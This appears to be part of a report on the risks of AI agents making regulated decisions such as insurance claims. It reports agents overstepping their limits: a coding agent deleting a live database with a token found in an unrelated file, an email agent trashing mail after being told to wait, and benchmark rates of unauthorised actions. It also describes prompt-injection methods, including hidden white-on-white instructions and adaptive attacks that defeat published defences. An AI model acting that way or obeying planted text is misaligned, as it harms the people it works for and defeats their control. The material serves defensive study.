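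All 11 extra catches depend on this treatment of web pages. When Waghmare and Sufi counted a web visit as ordinary reading, their software stopped 18 actions, the same number as the simple rule did. In the banking runs, all three rules stopped all six harmful actions. An insurer whose agent makes payments and never opens a web page might therefore gain little protection from the finer classes.

The extra protection added few approval requests. Across 1,209 harmless runs, Waghmare and Sufi's software would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under the simple rule. Sorting actions by reversibility therefore didn't reduce the number of approvals, and both totals are high. The agent originally completed its task in 770 of the harmless runs, but only 119 of those would have finished without an interruption. A replay also can't show what happens after the agent stops, and a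 reviewer might approve the attacker's payment anyway.

### Restoring an old version can erase newer work

Several people usually work on the same claim file. Suppose the agent edits it at ten, a colleague adds the plumber's phone number at eleven, and a supervisor restores the nine o'clock version at noon. Restoring that version removes the phone number along with the agent's edit.

Waghmare and Sufi reproduced this problem with four text files. Restoring the whole earlier version erased the later edit in all eight tests that included one. Another program restored a file only if nobody had edited it after the agent, which saved the colleague's work but left the agent's mistake in place. They also tried a three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current one. It removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's when the two were in separate paragraphs. When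 both had changed the same line, it made no change, so a person would have to resolve the conflict.

The failure in the database tests was harder to notice. An agent's tool created a table, and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table, the obvious way to undo the agent's work, also erased that row. The database then looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check against the starting state would have passed despite the lost row.

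In another test, a tool's change to a database record was already final when the tool reported back, so the database's own rollback command could not undo it. The test program could still restore the old value if it had saved a copy beforehand. In Git, which most programmers use to track versions of their code, a command meant to undo the agent's change instead removed a contributor's later change from the history and left the agent's in place.

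The same action can also be undone on one computer but not on another. When Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a simple form, reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting was lost in all three. An agent that closes a tab could therefore lose a claims handler's half-written assessment.

These small tests show that having an undo command is a poor reason to let an agent act alone. An insurer would have to test the command on its own system, with files that other people have changed since the agent acted. Waghmare and Sufi picked cases to probe particular claims about recovery, so the results don't show how often recovery fails in practice.

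### Costs that a better model cannot lower

It's tempting to think that a more capable model would find its way out of most mistakes. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, argue that for some actions this is impossible. They consider a user who changes an instruction while the agent is already working, and they sort the agent's earlier actions into four classes:

- *Idempotent* actions, such as reading a file, don't change the outside world. (The word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect.)
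- *Reversible* actions have an exact inverse. Deleting a file that the agent has just created is an example.
- *Compensable* actions have no exact inverse, but a later action can produce an acceptable result, such as cancelling a booking for a fee.
- *Irreversible* actions have no compensation, or only a prohibitively expensive one. A settled payment is their example.

The *Irreversibility Cost Principle* gives the cost of correcting each class of action when something the agent has already done conflicts with the new instruction. An idempotent action costs nothing to correct. Correcting a reversible action *a* costs C(*a*⁻¹), the cost of running its inverse, which is usually small. Correcting a compensable action costs C(comp(*a*)), the cost of its compensation, which is always greater than zero. If an irreversible action conflicts with the new instruction, the agent can't fully carry out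 that instruction.

The proof follows from the definitions. Suppose the agent has booked the surveyor with the €50 cancellation fee, and the policyholder then withdraws her claim. The agent can cancel the booking, but the insurer will owe €50. If the agent could cancel for free and leave everything as it was before the booking, the booking would have an exact inverse and would belong in the reversible class.

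So a model that plans better still can't lower the cost of a compensable action after taking it. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reducing these costs requires changing the tools or the order of work, for instance by adding a way to cancel or leaving payments until last. Some systems, such as *POLAR* (2026), search for a way to undo an action before they allow it.

A better model can still make fewer mistakes. If the insurer's agent books 1,000 surveyors a year and 40 of the bookings are wrong, the insurer pays a €50 fee for each, or €2,000 in total. A model that makes half as many mistakes saves €1,000, but each remaining mistake still costs €50. Buying a better model might be sensible when the fees are small. It's a worse answer when one mistake is very expensive, because the insurer would need an error rate close to zero.

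The principle is true by definition, so it is useful only if actions are classified correctly. Waghmare and Sufi's file tests show why this is difficult. Reversing an agent's edit may work right after the edit but destroy someone's work an hour later, so an action can become irreversible without the agent doing anything more. The definition of irreversible also includes actions that could be compensated for but would be too expensive to compensate.

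Another of Zhai and colleagues' conclusions seems too strong. They define a task's reversibility ratio, ρ, as the share of available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and conclude that an agent taking *n* actions will, on average, take at least (1 − ρ)*n* with unavoidable costs. This assumes that the agent uses all its tools about equally often. A claims agent with four tools for reading, one for payments and one for letters has a ratio of two-thirds, so the formula predicts almost seven such actions in twenty. If the agent reads nineteen times and pays once, it takes only one.

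Their experiments give the basic principle some support. Agents built on the model DeepSeek-V3 used simulated tools for tasks such as planning an event or a trip, and the instruction changed partway through. When all the tools were idempotent or reversible, an agent that undid its work and started again scored 3.93 out of 5, about the same as one that knew the final instruction from the beginning (3.89). When only a quarter of the tools were idempotent or reversible, the restarting agent scored 2.67 and the other scored 3.36. Part of that gap arose because restarted runs sometimes ran out of steps.

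An early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on when agents should hold back, points out. If the agent pays the repair firm before anyone inspects the kitchen, for example, the insurer can no longer withhold the money until the firm fixes poor work.

### Getting a payment back

A sender sometimes recovers a settled payment. The chances depend on the payment system and on what went wrong, as two American systems show.

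The association Nacha sets the rules for the ACH network, which carries many ordinary bank transfers in the United States, such as wage payments. According to Nacha's *Reversals and Enforcement*, a reversal must reach the recipient's bank within five banking days of settlement. The sender may reverse a payment only for specific errors, mainly a duplicate payment, a wrong recipient, a wrong amount or certain mistakes about the date.

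The reversal rules on this network cover an agent's clerical mistakes but not decisions based on false evidence. Suppose an American insurer's agent pays a kitchen claim. If it pays $40,000 instead of $4,000, the insurer can try to reverse the payment. The insurer can't do this if the only problem is that the policyholder invented the burst pipe, because the agent paid the right person the intended amount on the intended day, and a lie by the recipient isn't a listed ground for reversal.

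Even a permitted reversal can fail. The recipient's bank doesn't have to process it and may send it back if the account doesn't hold enough money, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). The insurer's bank can also ask for a payment back for any reason, including fraud. The recipient's bank may refuse but must reply within ten banking days, according to Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024). A dishonest claimant could easily empty the account in that time.

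An agent also shouldn't reverse payments for reasons that aren't on the list. If an insurer's agent did this with 500 payments and Nacha judged it reckless, the fine could reach $500,000.

Instant payments don't have even the five-day window. The rules for FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment system, require the recipient's bank to make the money available immediately after accepting the payment (eCFR, *Funds Transfers Through the FedNow Service*, 2022). The bank may generally rely on the account number even if the name on the payment belongs to someone else, so one wrong digit can send the money to a stranger. Lead Bank tells developers that neither FedNow nor its private-sector counterpart, RTP, supports reversals, so the sender can only ask for the money back.

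Before the payment is final, the recipient's bank can take extra time to accept it if it has reasonable cause to believe that the recipient isn't entitled to the money. PYMNTS's *FedNow Will Let Banks Delay Instant Payments to Prevent Fraud* reports that the Federal Reserve declined to offer similar protection for errors and misdirected payments. The extra time probably wouldn't help much with a false insurance claim, because the recipient's bank sees a normal-looking $4,000 payment from an insurer and never sees the forged invoice.

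Under the FedNow rules, a bank may have to refund a consumer for an unauthorised transfer even though it has no right to reverse the payment. The consumer gets the money back, but the bank bears the loss. This refund doesn't help an insurer whose own agent sent the payment.

An undo window helps only if somebody notices the mistake before it closes. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that receive ambiguous requests. In one example, a user asks the agent to cancel a customer's flight reservation, and the search reports two matches but displays only one. When the researchers told 13 agents that they could undo the action and gave them a tool to do so, agents that had previously held back acted more often. Twelve agents acted despite the sign of a second match, and 11 of those told the user about the problem in at most half of the cases.

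These were older models. In the version without an undo tool, the newest Claude and GPT models always looked up the second match and never went ahead, so they might also handle an undo tool more responsibly. The undo tool arguably made things worse with the older models, because they took more risks and the user often had no reason to undo the action while that was still possible.

### Reversing a decision and reversing its effects

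An insurer can nearly always reverse a decision in its own records, but its effects on the patient are harder to reverse. Suppose a health insurer's agent refuses twelve sessions of physiotherapy after a knee operation, and the patient wins an appeal ten weeks later. The insurer can approve and pay for all twelve sessions, but after ten weeks without treatment, the knee may never bend as far as it would have with prompt care. Waghmare and Sufi note that even an action that someone can compensate for may do serious harm first.

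The kitchen claim is easier to put right because the loss is mostly money. If the policyholder had savings and repaired the kitchen at once, paying her €4,000 with interest nearly makes up for the refusal. If she couldn't afford the repair, mould may have spread behind the walls by the time the insurer reverses the refusal. The agent made the same entry in both cases. How long a refusal can stand before it does lasting harm depends on the customer's savings, health and housing, which have little to do with the insurer's deadline for appeals.

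An insurer can easily stop a notice before it goes out, but after delivery it can only send a correction. If it switches from posting letters the next morning to emailing them instantly, it loses the evening in which a supervisor could have pulled the letter. It may not realise that this delay served as a safeguard. By the time a correction is sent, the policyholder may have thrown out her ruined cupboards, which an assessor would need as evidence to look at the claim again.

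Disclosed data has no dependable undo window. Suppose the agent is sending the repair firm the kitchen's measurements but mistakenly attaches the whole claim file, including the letter about the policyholder's depression. The insurer can ask the firm to delete the file, but it can't verify that nobody read or copied it. A backup doesn't help either, because it can restore lost data but can't remove the firm's copy. A disclosure is easier to remedy when the information can be replaced. A bank can make a stolen card number useless to a thief by issuing a new one, but a medical history can't be replaced.

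A wrongly renewed prescription becomes harder to undo in stages. A doctor or pharmacist can cancel it until the pharmacy hands over the drug. After that, someone has to reach the patient before the next dose. Once the patient has taken the drug, doctors can watch for harm and sometimes treat it, but they can't restore the patient's earlier state. The length of each stage varies, and the stages may be especially short for a renewal, because a patient who has taken the same tablets for years has little reason to hesitate.

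Missed deadlines are different because an agent can cause them by doing nothing. If the agent never forwards the policyholder's complaint, her time to go to court may run out. The insurer can waive its own deadlines, but it usually can't extend one that a court controls. Neither Waghmare and Sufi's classes nor an approval gate helps here, because both apply to tool calls, and an agent that fails to forward a complaint makes no call to classify or approve.

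## How agents do irreversible damage without an attacker

An agent can do lasting damage even when nobody is trying to deceive it. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database while working on something else. Two months earlier, another began clearing out its user's email after she had told it to wait. Both agents had instructions that should have prevented this.

### The PocketOS deletion

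PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company had a coding agent at work in its staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes. The agent was Cursor, a popular programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The next day Jer Crane, the company's founder, posted an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The events went like this:

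1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that the login details it had weren't the ones the system expected.
2. Without asking anyone, it tried to fix this by deleting a volume, the storage space that holds a database, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway.
3. To do that it needed a token, which works like a password for software. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses.
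4. The agent sent Railway a single deletion request with the token attached, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the live database. Nine seconds later the data had disappeared, along with the backups on the same volume.

The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental desks to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from card payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

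Railway recovered all of PocketOS's data, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's article for the company, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The deletion had made PocketOS's backups look unavailable, but Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, even for customers who never set up backups. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion requested by software, as it already did for deletions on its website. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported that the disruption lasted 30 hours.

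PocketOS still could not undo the deletion itself, and got its database back only because someone else had kept a copy. A slightly different mistake might have ended worse. Another Railway customer lost data through a command run inside the database and asked for a similar recovery. Someone replying in the forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, called the two cases "two very different scenarios".

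Crane writes that every Railway token is in effect all-powerful. Abdelwahab replies for Railway that narrower tokens existed, such as ones limited to a single project, but concedes that Railway didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Most of the narrower tokens restrict only where a token works, and don't restrict which actions it can take there. A token limited to the staging environment would presumably have protected the live database, but one limited to the right project might not have.

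When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule it had broken, against destructive commands the user hadn't requested, though that rule was about Git commands and strictly speaking didn't cover deleting a volume at a hosting company. Crane calls this answer a confession, but it's weak evidence about the cause, like the reasons in an agent's refusal letter. Still, the guess about staging fits what happened, and Abdelwahab thinks agents often fail to distinguish test systems from live ones.

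An insurance agent could make a similar mistake with the kitchen claim. Suppose the policyholder mistypes a digit of her account number, and the payment tool rejects the transfer because the name doesn't match. The agent should ask her for the right number. But if it can also edit customer records, it could clear the error by changing the name on file to match the account, and then send €4,000 to a stranger.

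Insurers may also test an agent on copies of old claims before letting it handle new ones. If the test system is still connected to the live letter service, the agent will send real refusal letters when it practises refusing claims.

### Instructions that disappear during a long task

Summer Yue is director of alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026 she was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, on a small desktop computer. She told it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to the post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent started moving messages to the trash in bulk. It continued after Yue sent it several messages from her phone, including "Stop don't do anything", so she ran to the computer to shut it down.

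Readers later told her that OpenClaw recognises a plain "stop" as a command, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. That could explain why her longer messages had no effect.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026) reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* mentions hundreds of emails. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempted deletion. The commands in Yue's screenshot put messages in the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so she could probably have restored most of them.

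Yue blames compaction, which she says made the agent lose her instruction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a task's text gets close to that limit, the software has a model summarize it, discards the original and continues from the summary. Yue had tried the agent for weeks on a small test inbox without trouble, partly because that inbox never triggered compaction. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger it.

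In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this explanation is plausible. They gave an agent running the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox and a similar instruction, let the text grow to roughly 75,000 words, compacted it into a summary, and then sent a neutral message such as "continue". In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted mail without approval in 30. The summary omitted the instruction in 75 sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions.

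Yue's explanation is probably right, though losing the instruction isn't the only problem. When Wang and colleagues repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted mail in 13 sessions. In at least one session, the summary had turned a request for suggestions into a plan to delete, which may partly explain the deletions.

Across Wang and colleagues' wider tests, only 17% of such instructions survived compaction. But *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 real programming sessions and found that 81% of users' constraints made it into the next summary. Instructions about what not to do or touch went missing 37% of the time, compared with 6% for descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a prohibition.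 Lost instructions don't explain every violation, because in their separate tests of rule-breaking, agents started cheating before the first compaction.

An insurer can protect its standing rules fairly easily, because agent software can supply them again after each compaction. Instructions about a single case are more likely to be lost. Suppose a handler tells the agent not to write to the policyholder until the plumber's report arrives, and a 200-page surveyor's file then triggers compaction. If the summary omits that instruction but includes the facts that an exclusion applies and the refusal letter is ready, the obvious next step is to send the letter.

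### Requests that leave the limits unstated

Users often don't tell the agent what is off limits. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, wrote 500 small programming tasks that an agent can finish without doing anything the user didn't authorise. In one, a user asks for a quick tidy of a folder with five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and one is an old backup with the only copy of some live passwords. Three of the four products they tested deleted the backup.

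Qu and colleagues ran a separate set of 76 tasks in two versions that differed only in whether the prompt stated what the agent was allowed to do. When the prompt left this out, the share of runs with an out-of-scope action rose from 0% to 17.1% with Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9% to 15.8% with it running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

This result probably overstates how much a paragraph of instructions would help an insurer, because Qu and colleagues picked those 76 tasks by hand. In the larger set, where the wording, the clutter in the folder and other features also varied, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points. The rates themselves may also be somewhat high, since a person who rechecked 50 runs confirmed only about three-quarters of the violations that the scoring software flagged.

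A claims handler might ask the agent to clear out duplicate invoices before an audit. If the repair firm first billed €2,800 and later sent a second version for €4,000, an agent that deletes the older invoice removes the only evidence that the price went up.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests agents beyond programming. The researchers took 44 real cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions and turned them into AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks in ten fields, including healthcare, law and finance (which covers insurance claims). Each task specifies what the user asked for, what counts as finishing, and which actions the user did not authorise.

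They ran every task with four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, on three agent frameworks, the software that connects a model to its tools and runs the agent loop. This gave 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. The agent took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst. A configuration's task completion rate had no correlation with its rate of unauthorised actions.

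| Comparison | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| The unauthorised action would do direct harm, or would not | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Ordinary pressure or a planted malicious instruction | 23.5% or 17.6% |
| The agent asked the user before finishing, or did not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

At high reasoning effort, the rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol but rose from 16.2% to 19.6% for Claude Sonnet 5, so an insurer can't assume that paying for more reasoning will keep its agent within bounds. The difference between harmful and harmless actions was small enough to be due to chance, so the agents weren't clearly more careful when a mistake would hurt someone.

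The comparison with malicious instructions comes from 87 matched pairs of tasks. Ordinary pressure includes an old instruction that no longer applies, or a permitted route that takes more steps than a forbidden one. For the kitchen claim, the proper way to pay might take four steps while an emergency payment tool takes one. It's a little surprising that such pressure led agents astray more often than an attack did. This doesn't mean attackers matter less, because the planted instructions in the test were fixed, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting one until it works.

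The result for asking is encouraging, but the agents chose when to ask, so it may only mean that they ask more questions in runs where they are also more careful. In 313 runs, the agent both overstepped and asked the user something. In 214 of these, it asked only after it had first overstepped, which is too late if the action is irreversible.

Zhang and colleagues' test doesn't support their conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them. Every task put the agent under some kind of pressure, and the researchers deliberately left the forbidden action technically possible. The 19.2% figure also isn't the rate for work without an attacker, because 118 of the 286 tasks contain a malicious instruction. *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up to *Overeager Coding Agents*, found overstepping in 19.5% of harmless requests, but its scenarios were also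 built to provoke it.

An insurer with mostly routine claims could see a much lower rate. The rate on difficult claims could be higher, because AuthorizationBench counts only the unauthorised actions that its designers listed in advance and stops each run after about five minutes. Repeating a task also gives the agent more chances to overstep. When the researchers ran 30 of the tasks three times with every configuration, the agent overstepped at least once in 24.3% of the task-configuration pairs. The matched comparisons are more useful than any of these overall rates, because both versions of a task give the agent the same opportunity to overstep.

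AuthorizationBench also can't show whether an agent is too cautious. *DelegationBench* (2026) notes that it measures only overreach, and cites other research in which models asked to judge proposed actions blocked authorised ones far more often than they allowed unsafe ones. An insurer that chose the agent with the lowest overreach rate might get one that leaves valid claims unpaid for weeks.

### Whether the fault lies with access control

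Many programmers would call the PocketOS deletion an ordinary security failure in which the AI was incidental. The Daily WTF, a site about programming mistakes, criticised both the token's unrestricted permissions and PocketOS's decision to keep the token in its code. The Freedom of the Press Foundation partly blamed the loss on the decision to give an agent access to the live system at all.

Crane largely agrees that the protection must come from outside the model. He argues that rules in a prompt are only advice, so tokens and the systems that accept them must enforce the rules. He cites a Cursor agent that acknowledged a user's message, "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and then ran more commands. Yue's case supports the same argument, because she had asked only for suggestions, and an agent that could read email but not delete it could have made them.

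In Qu and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code and in 1.1% in OpenHands, a framework that stops to ask before continuing. The model was the same, so the difference came from the software around it.

OpenHands did not have that advantage in AuthorizationBench, where its average rate was 18.1%, against 19.6% and 19.7% for the other two frameworks. The averages for the four models varied more, from 15.4% to 23.7%. Agents on every framework could ask the user but didn't have to. The forced pause was therefore probably what helped in Qu and colleagues' tests, and an insurer that picked OpenHands but let the agent run without pauses might gain very little.

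The access-control argument seems right about PocketOS. With a token that could only manage web addresses, the agent couldn't have deleted the database, however badly it misread the situation. The model still deserves some of the blame. An employee who came across a master key while fixing a login problem would normally ask before using it, and companies rely on that kind of judgement because they never get every permission right.

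The argument is weaker for regulated decisions. Access control works by withholding permissions that the agent doesn't need, but a claims agent needs permission to pay claims and, if the insurer automates refusals, to send them. The insurer can cap payments at €5,000 and keep the agent out of customers' bank details, which would stop the €4,000 from going to a stranger. Such limits can't stop the agent from refusing the claim before the plumber's report arrives, because it sends early and proper refusals through the same tool. Unless an approval gate holds the letter, the insurer depends on the model to wait for the report.

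## How untrusted input changes what an agent decides

The failures described so far were accidental. But a claims agent also reads material from people who want a particular decision. They can plant an instruction in a document for the model to follow (prompt injection) or lie about the facts (false evidence). Developers have made prompt injection much less effective since 2025, but that does little against false evidence, because even a model that ignored every planted instruction could still pay a convincing forged invoice.

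### Why a model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

A well-built database keeps commands apart from data. When an insurer's website saves a customer's name, it can send the command and the name separately, so the database stores the name as text even if it looks like a command.

A language model processes instructions and data together, calculating each new token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text in front of it, including both the insurer's instruction and the invoice. The agent's software marks which text came from the insurer and which came from a tool, and developers train models to give the insurer's text priority. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learned the priority from examples, so it strongly tends to follow that priority but isn't guaranteed to. The invoice also has to influence the next tool call, because the agent couldn't settle the claim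 without using it.

*When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also takes the view that current models can't reliably separate data from instructions.

An attack on the kitchen claim could start with instructions hidden in the invoice, perhaps as white text on a white background. The agent's software extracts all the text in the file, visible or not, and the model reads it. If the model treats the instructions as part of its task, it might then send the claim file to an outsider or mark the claim as approved. A handler who opens the same file sees an ordinary invoice. Emails and web pages can carry hidden instructions too, and the attacker doesn't have to choose a victim. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can affect every vulnerable agent that summarises those inboxes.

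The passage may not look like an attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that attackers often presented their own task as something the agent had to finish before it could do the user's. In another of the paper's tests, the attack redefined the categories into which a model was sorting texts, and it was hard to detect because the output kept its normal form. An invoice that changed what the agent counts as sudden damage would be similarly hard to spot, because the agent's decision would still look normal.

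### Why applicants have an advantage

An office agent may come across hostile text by accident, whereas in a regulated decision the deployer asks people with a stake in the result to send documents. This happens outside insurance too. Nannini and colleagues describe recruitment agents that screen CVs and draft rejection emails, and finance agents that extract data from PDF invoices and trigger payments.

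A refused applicant can also try again. The law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal, and a dishonest applicant can use those reasons to work out which part of the file to change.

A policyholder can't report the same burst pipe 200 times without somebody noticing. But a repair firm could put the same passage in hundreds of customers' invoices, and a job applicant can send one CV to 200 employers, many of which may use the same screening software. Anyone who knows which model an insurer uses can probably buy access to it and test passages on it in private.

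People already hide text in documents that an AI system might read. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 research papers, from 14 institutions in eight countries, with hidden text that asked AI tools for a favourable review. One researcher defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. In October 2025, The New York Times reported that the staffing company ManpowerGroup was finding hidden text in around 100,000 CVs a year, about a tenth of those it scanned.

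It's unclear how often hidden instructions have worked, and counts of them leave out any that nobody found. Public reports of hidden instructions in insurance claims are hard to find, perhaps because insurers have little reason to publicise them. Doctored evidence is better documented. Allianz's British business said cases involving digitally altered images and documents rose by 300% between 2021–22 and 2022–23.

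### False evidence

*False evidence* is untrusted input that contains no instruction but misstates the facts the decision depends on. Suppose a claimant changes the total on the invoice from €2,800 to €4,000. The agent reads the false amount, finds that the policy covers burst pipes and pays, as the insurer told it to.

Even if a developer solved prompt injection completely, so that no sentence in an invoice could work as an instruction, the agent would still have to take the amount, the date and the cause of the damage from the claimant's documents. The defence would protect the insurer's instructions, but the agent could still base its decision on a false invoice.

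A more capable model might notice more forgeries, such as an invoice whose tax doesn't add up or a photograph taken before the policy began. This helps against careless fraud. But a claimant can ask a similar model to find the same inconsistencies and correct them before submitting the claim.

Resisting planted instructions and doubting what people say also seem to be separate skills. Anthropic's September 2026 system card covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two products built on the same underlying model. On one large injection benchmark, Fable 5.1 resisted attacks better than any earlier Claude model. But in Anthropic's tests of general behaviour, Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify more readily than the earlier Opus 5 did.

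Injection and false evidence can be hard to tell apart. A note on the invoice might claim that the insurer's surveyor has already approved the repair, which could have the same effect as an instruction to skip a check. Training a model to ignore commands in documents may not help, because the note is phrased as a fact. The insurer has to look for the approval in its own records.

False evidence can hurt the person the decision is about as well as the deployer. A landlord who wants a tenant out might send a benefits office a false report that the tenant has moved. If the agent stops the payments, the tenant may not know what the landlord wrote.

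### An experiment with medical advice

In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tried to make chatbots recommend unsafe treatments. They wrote 12 scenarios and tested them on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small models. They ran each scenario on each model three times with an attack and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations. In the attacks, a program added the attacker's text to the patient's third message. They counted an attack as successful if the chatbot then made an unsafe recommendation.

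The models gave bad advice in 102 of the 108 conversations with an attack (94.4%), compared with four of the 108 without one. In 75 of the attacked conversations, the bad advice persisted when the patient followed up. In one scenario, a pregnant patient had nausea and the attack promoted thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend it in all three attempts, while the other two models recommended it every time.

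Lee and colleagues report a success rate of 91.7% for the most dangerous scenarios. They seem to have swapped it with the rate for the next level of harm, because the counts match their list of scenarios only if the two are switched. The correct figure is probably 93.3%, which makes little difference.

They then tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, with five attacks on each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug all five times, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so four times. None of them recommended it without an attack.

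These results probably overstate the danger from an attacker's text in a claim-file document. The tests put that text in the patient's own message, as if malicious software in the browser had altered it, and models are supposed to follow instructions in that message. Newer models have also replaced all six that were tested. But these were only chatbots, and the same attack might lead an agent to renew the prescription itself. Red-team testers later manipulated Doctronic, the AI system in Utah's prescription trial, in a comparable way.

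In the most dangerous scenarios, the attacker's text included invented meta-analyses and guideline extracts. Lee and colleagues conclude that models can't reliably tell real sources from properly formatted fakes. They may well be right, but the experiment doesn't quite show this, because the fake studies were always part of an injection. To measure the effect of false evidence separately, they would have needed conversations in which the patient supplied a fake study and nothing else.

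### Twelve defences against an attacker who adapts

Developers often test a defence on a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that passing such a test is weak evidence that the defence works, because a real attacker will look at the defence and try something else. They attacked 12 published defences, each with a method they expected to work against it. Most of these defences had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero. The automated methods tried pieces of text, scored how close each came to working, and kept and changed the best ones. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

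Two of the defences mainly targeted jailbreaks, in which the user is the one trying to misuse the model. These are some of the results for prompt injection:

| Defence | How it works | Success rate of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the boundary between trusted and untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
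| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate classifier to look for attacks | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate classifier to look for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences that only change the prompt, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. An insurer that saw only those figures would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

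Business documents are particularly hard for classifiers. Many successful attacks looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block harmless text. The insurer would then hold up honest claims because a plumber wrote something like "please pay within 14 days". Nasr and colleagues still consider classifiers useful because they stop some unsophisticated attacks and are easy to add.

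Nasr and colleagues assumed plenty of computing power, and when their program attacked classifiers, it had access to the classifier's confidence scores. A claimant sees only the decision. But the people in the competition also had limited information, and they did better than the program. On a subset of the defences, they collectively succeeded in every scenario, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Hundreds of people were trying, and one success was enough, so the competition is a fairly good model of an online forum where people share text that works, but a poor model of a single dishonest policyholder.

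### Attack success rates in 2026

Newer models do much better, at least against known attacks. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people try to get agents to leak data, destroy files or send money, and it turns the most widely effective attacks into a benchmark. According to Anthropic's September card, a single attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports a 15-attempt success rate of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies used slightly different sets of attacks and different safeguards, so their results are only roughly comparable. Anthropic has since released a newer model (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

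These rates can change when the attacks change. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, The Decoder reported. In the September card, the rate for the same model is 4.8%, after the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

In other tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic used Shade for coding and for operating a computer through its screen. Shade is a Gray Swan program that trains on the test scenarios themselves and then gets 200 attempts at each. For web browsing, Anthropic used fixed attacks that had worked against an older model. The safeguards were probes, which inspect the result of each tool call before the model acts on it. The browser test also included a classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

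| Test | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios with at least one success, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, against a newly strengthened Shade | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer, against Shade | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing, against fixed attacks | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

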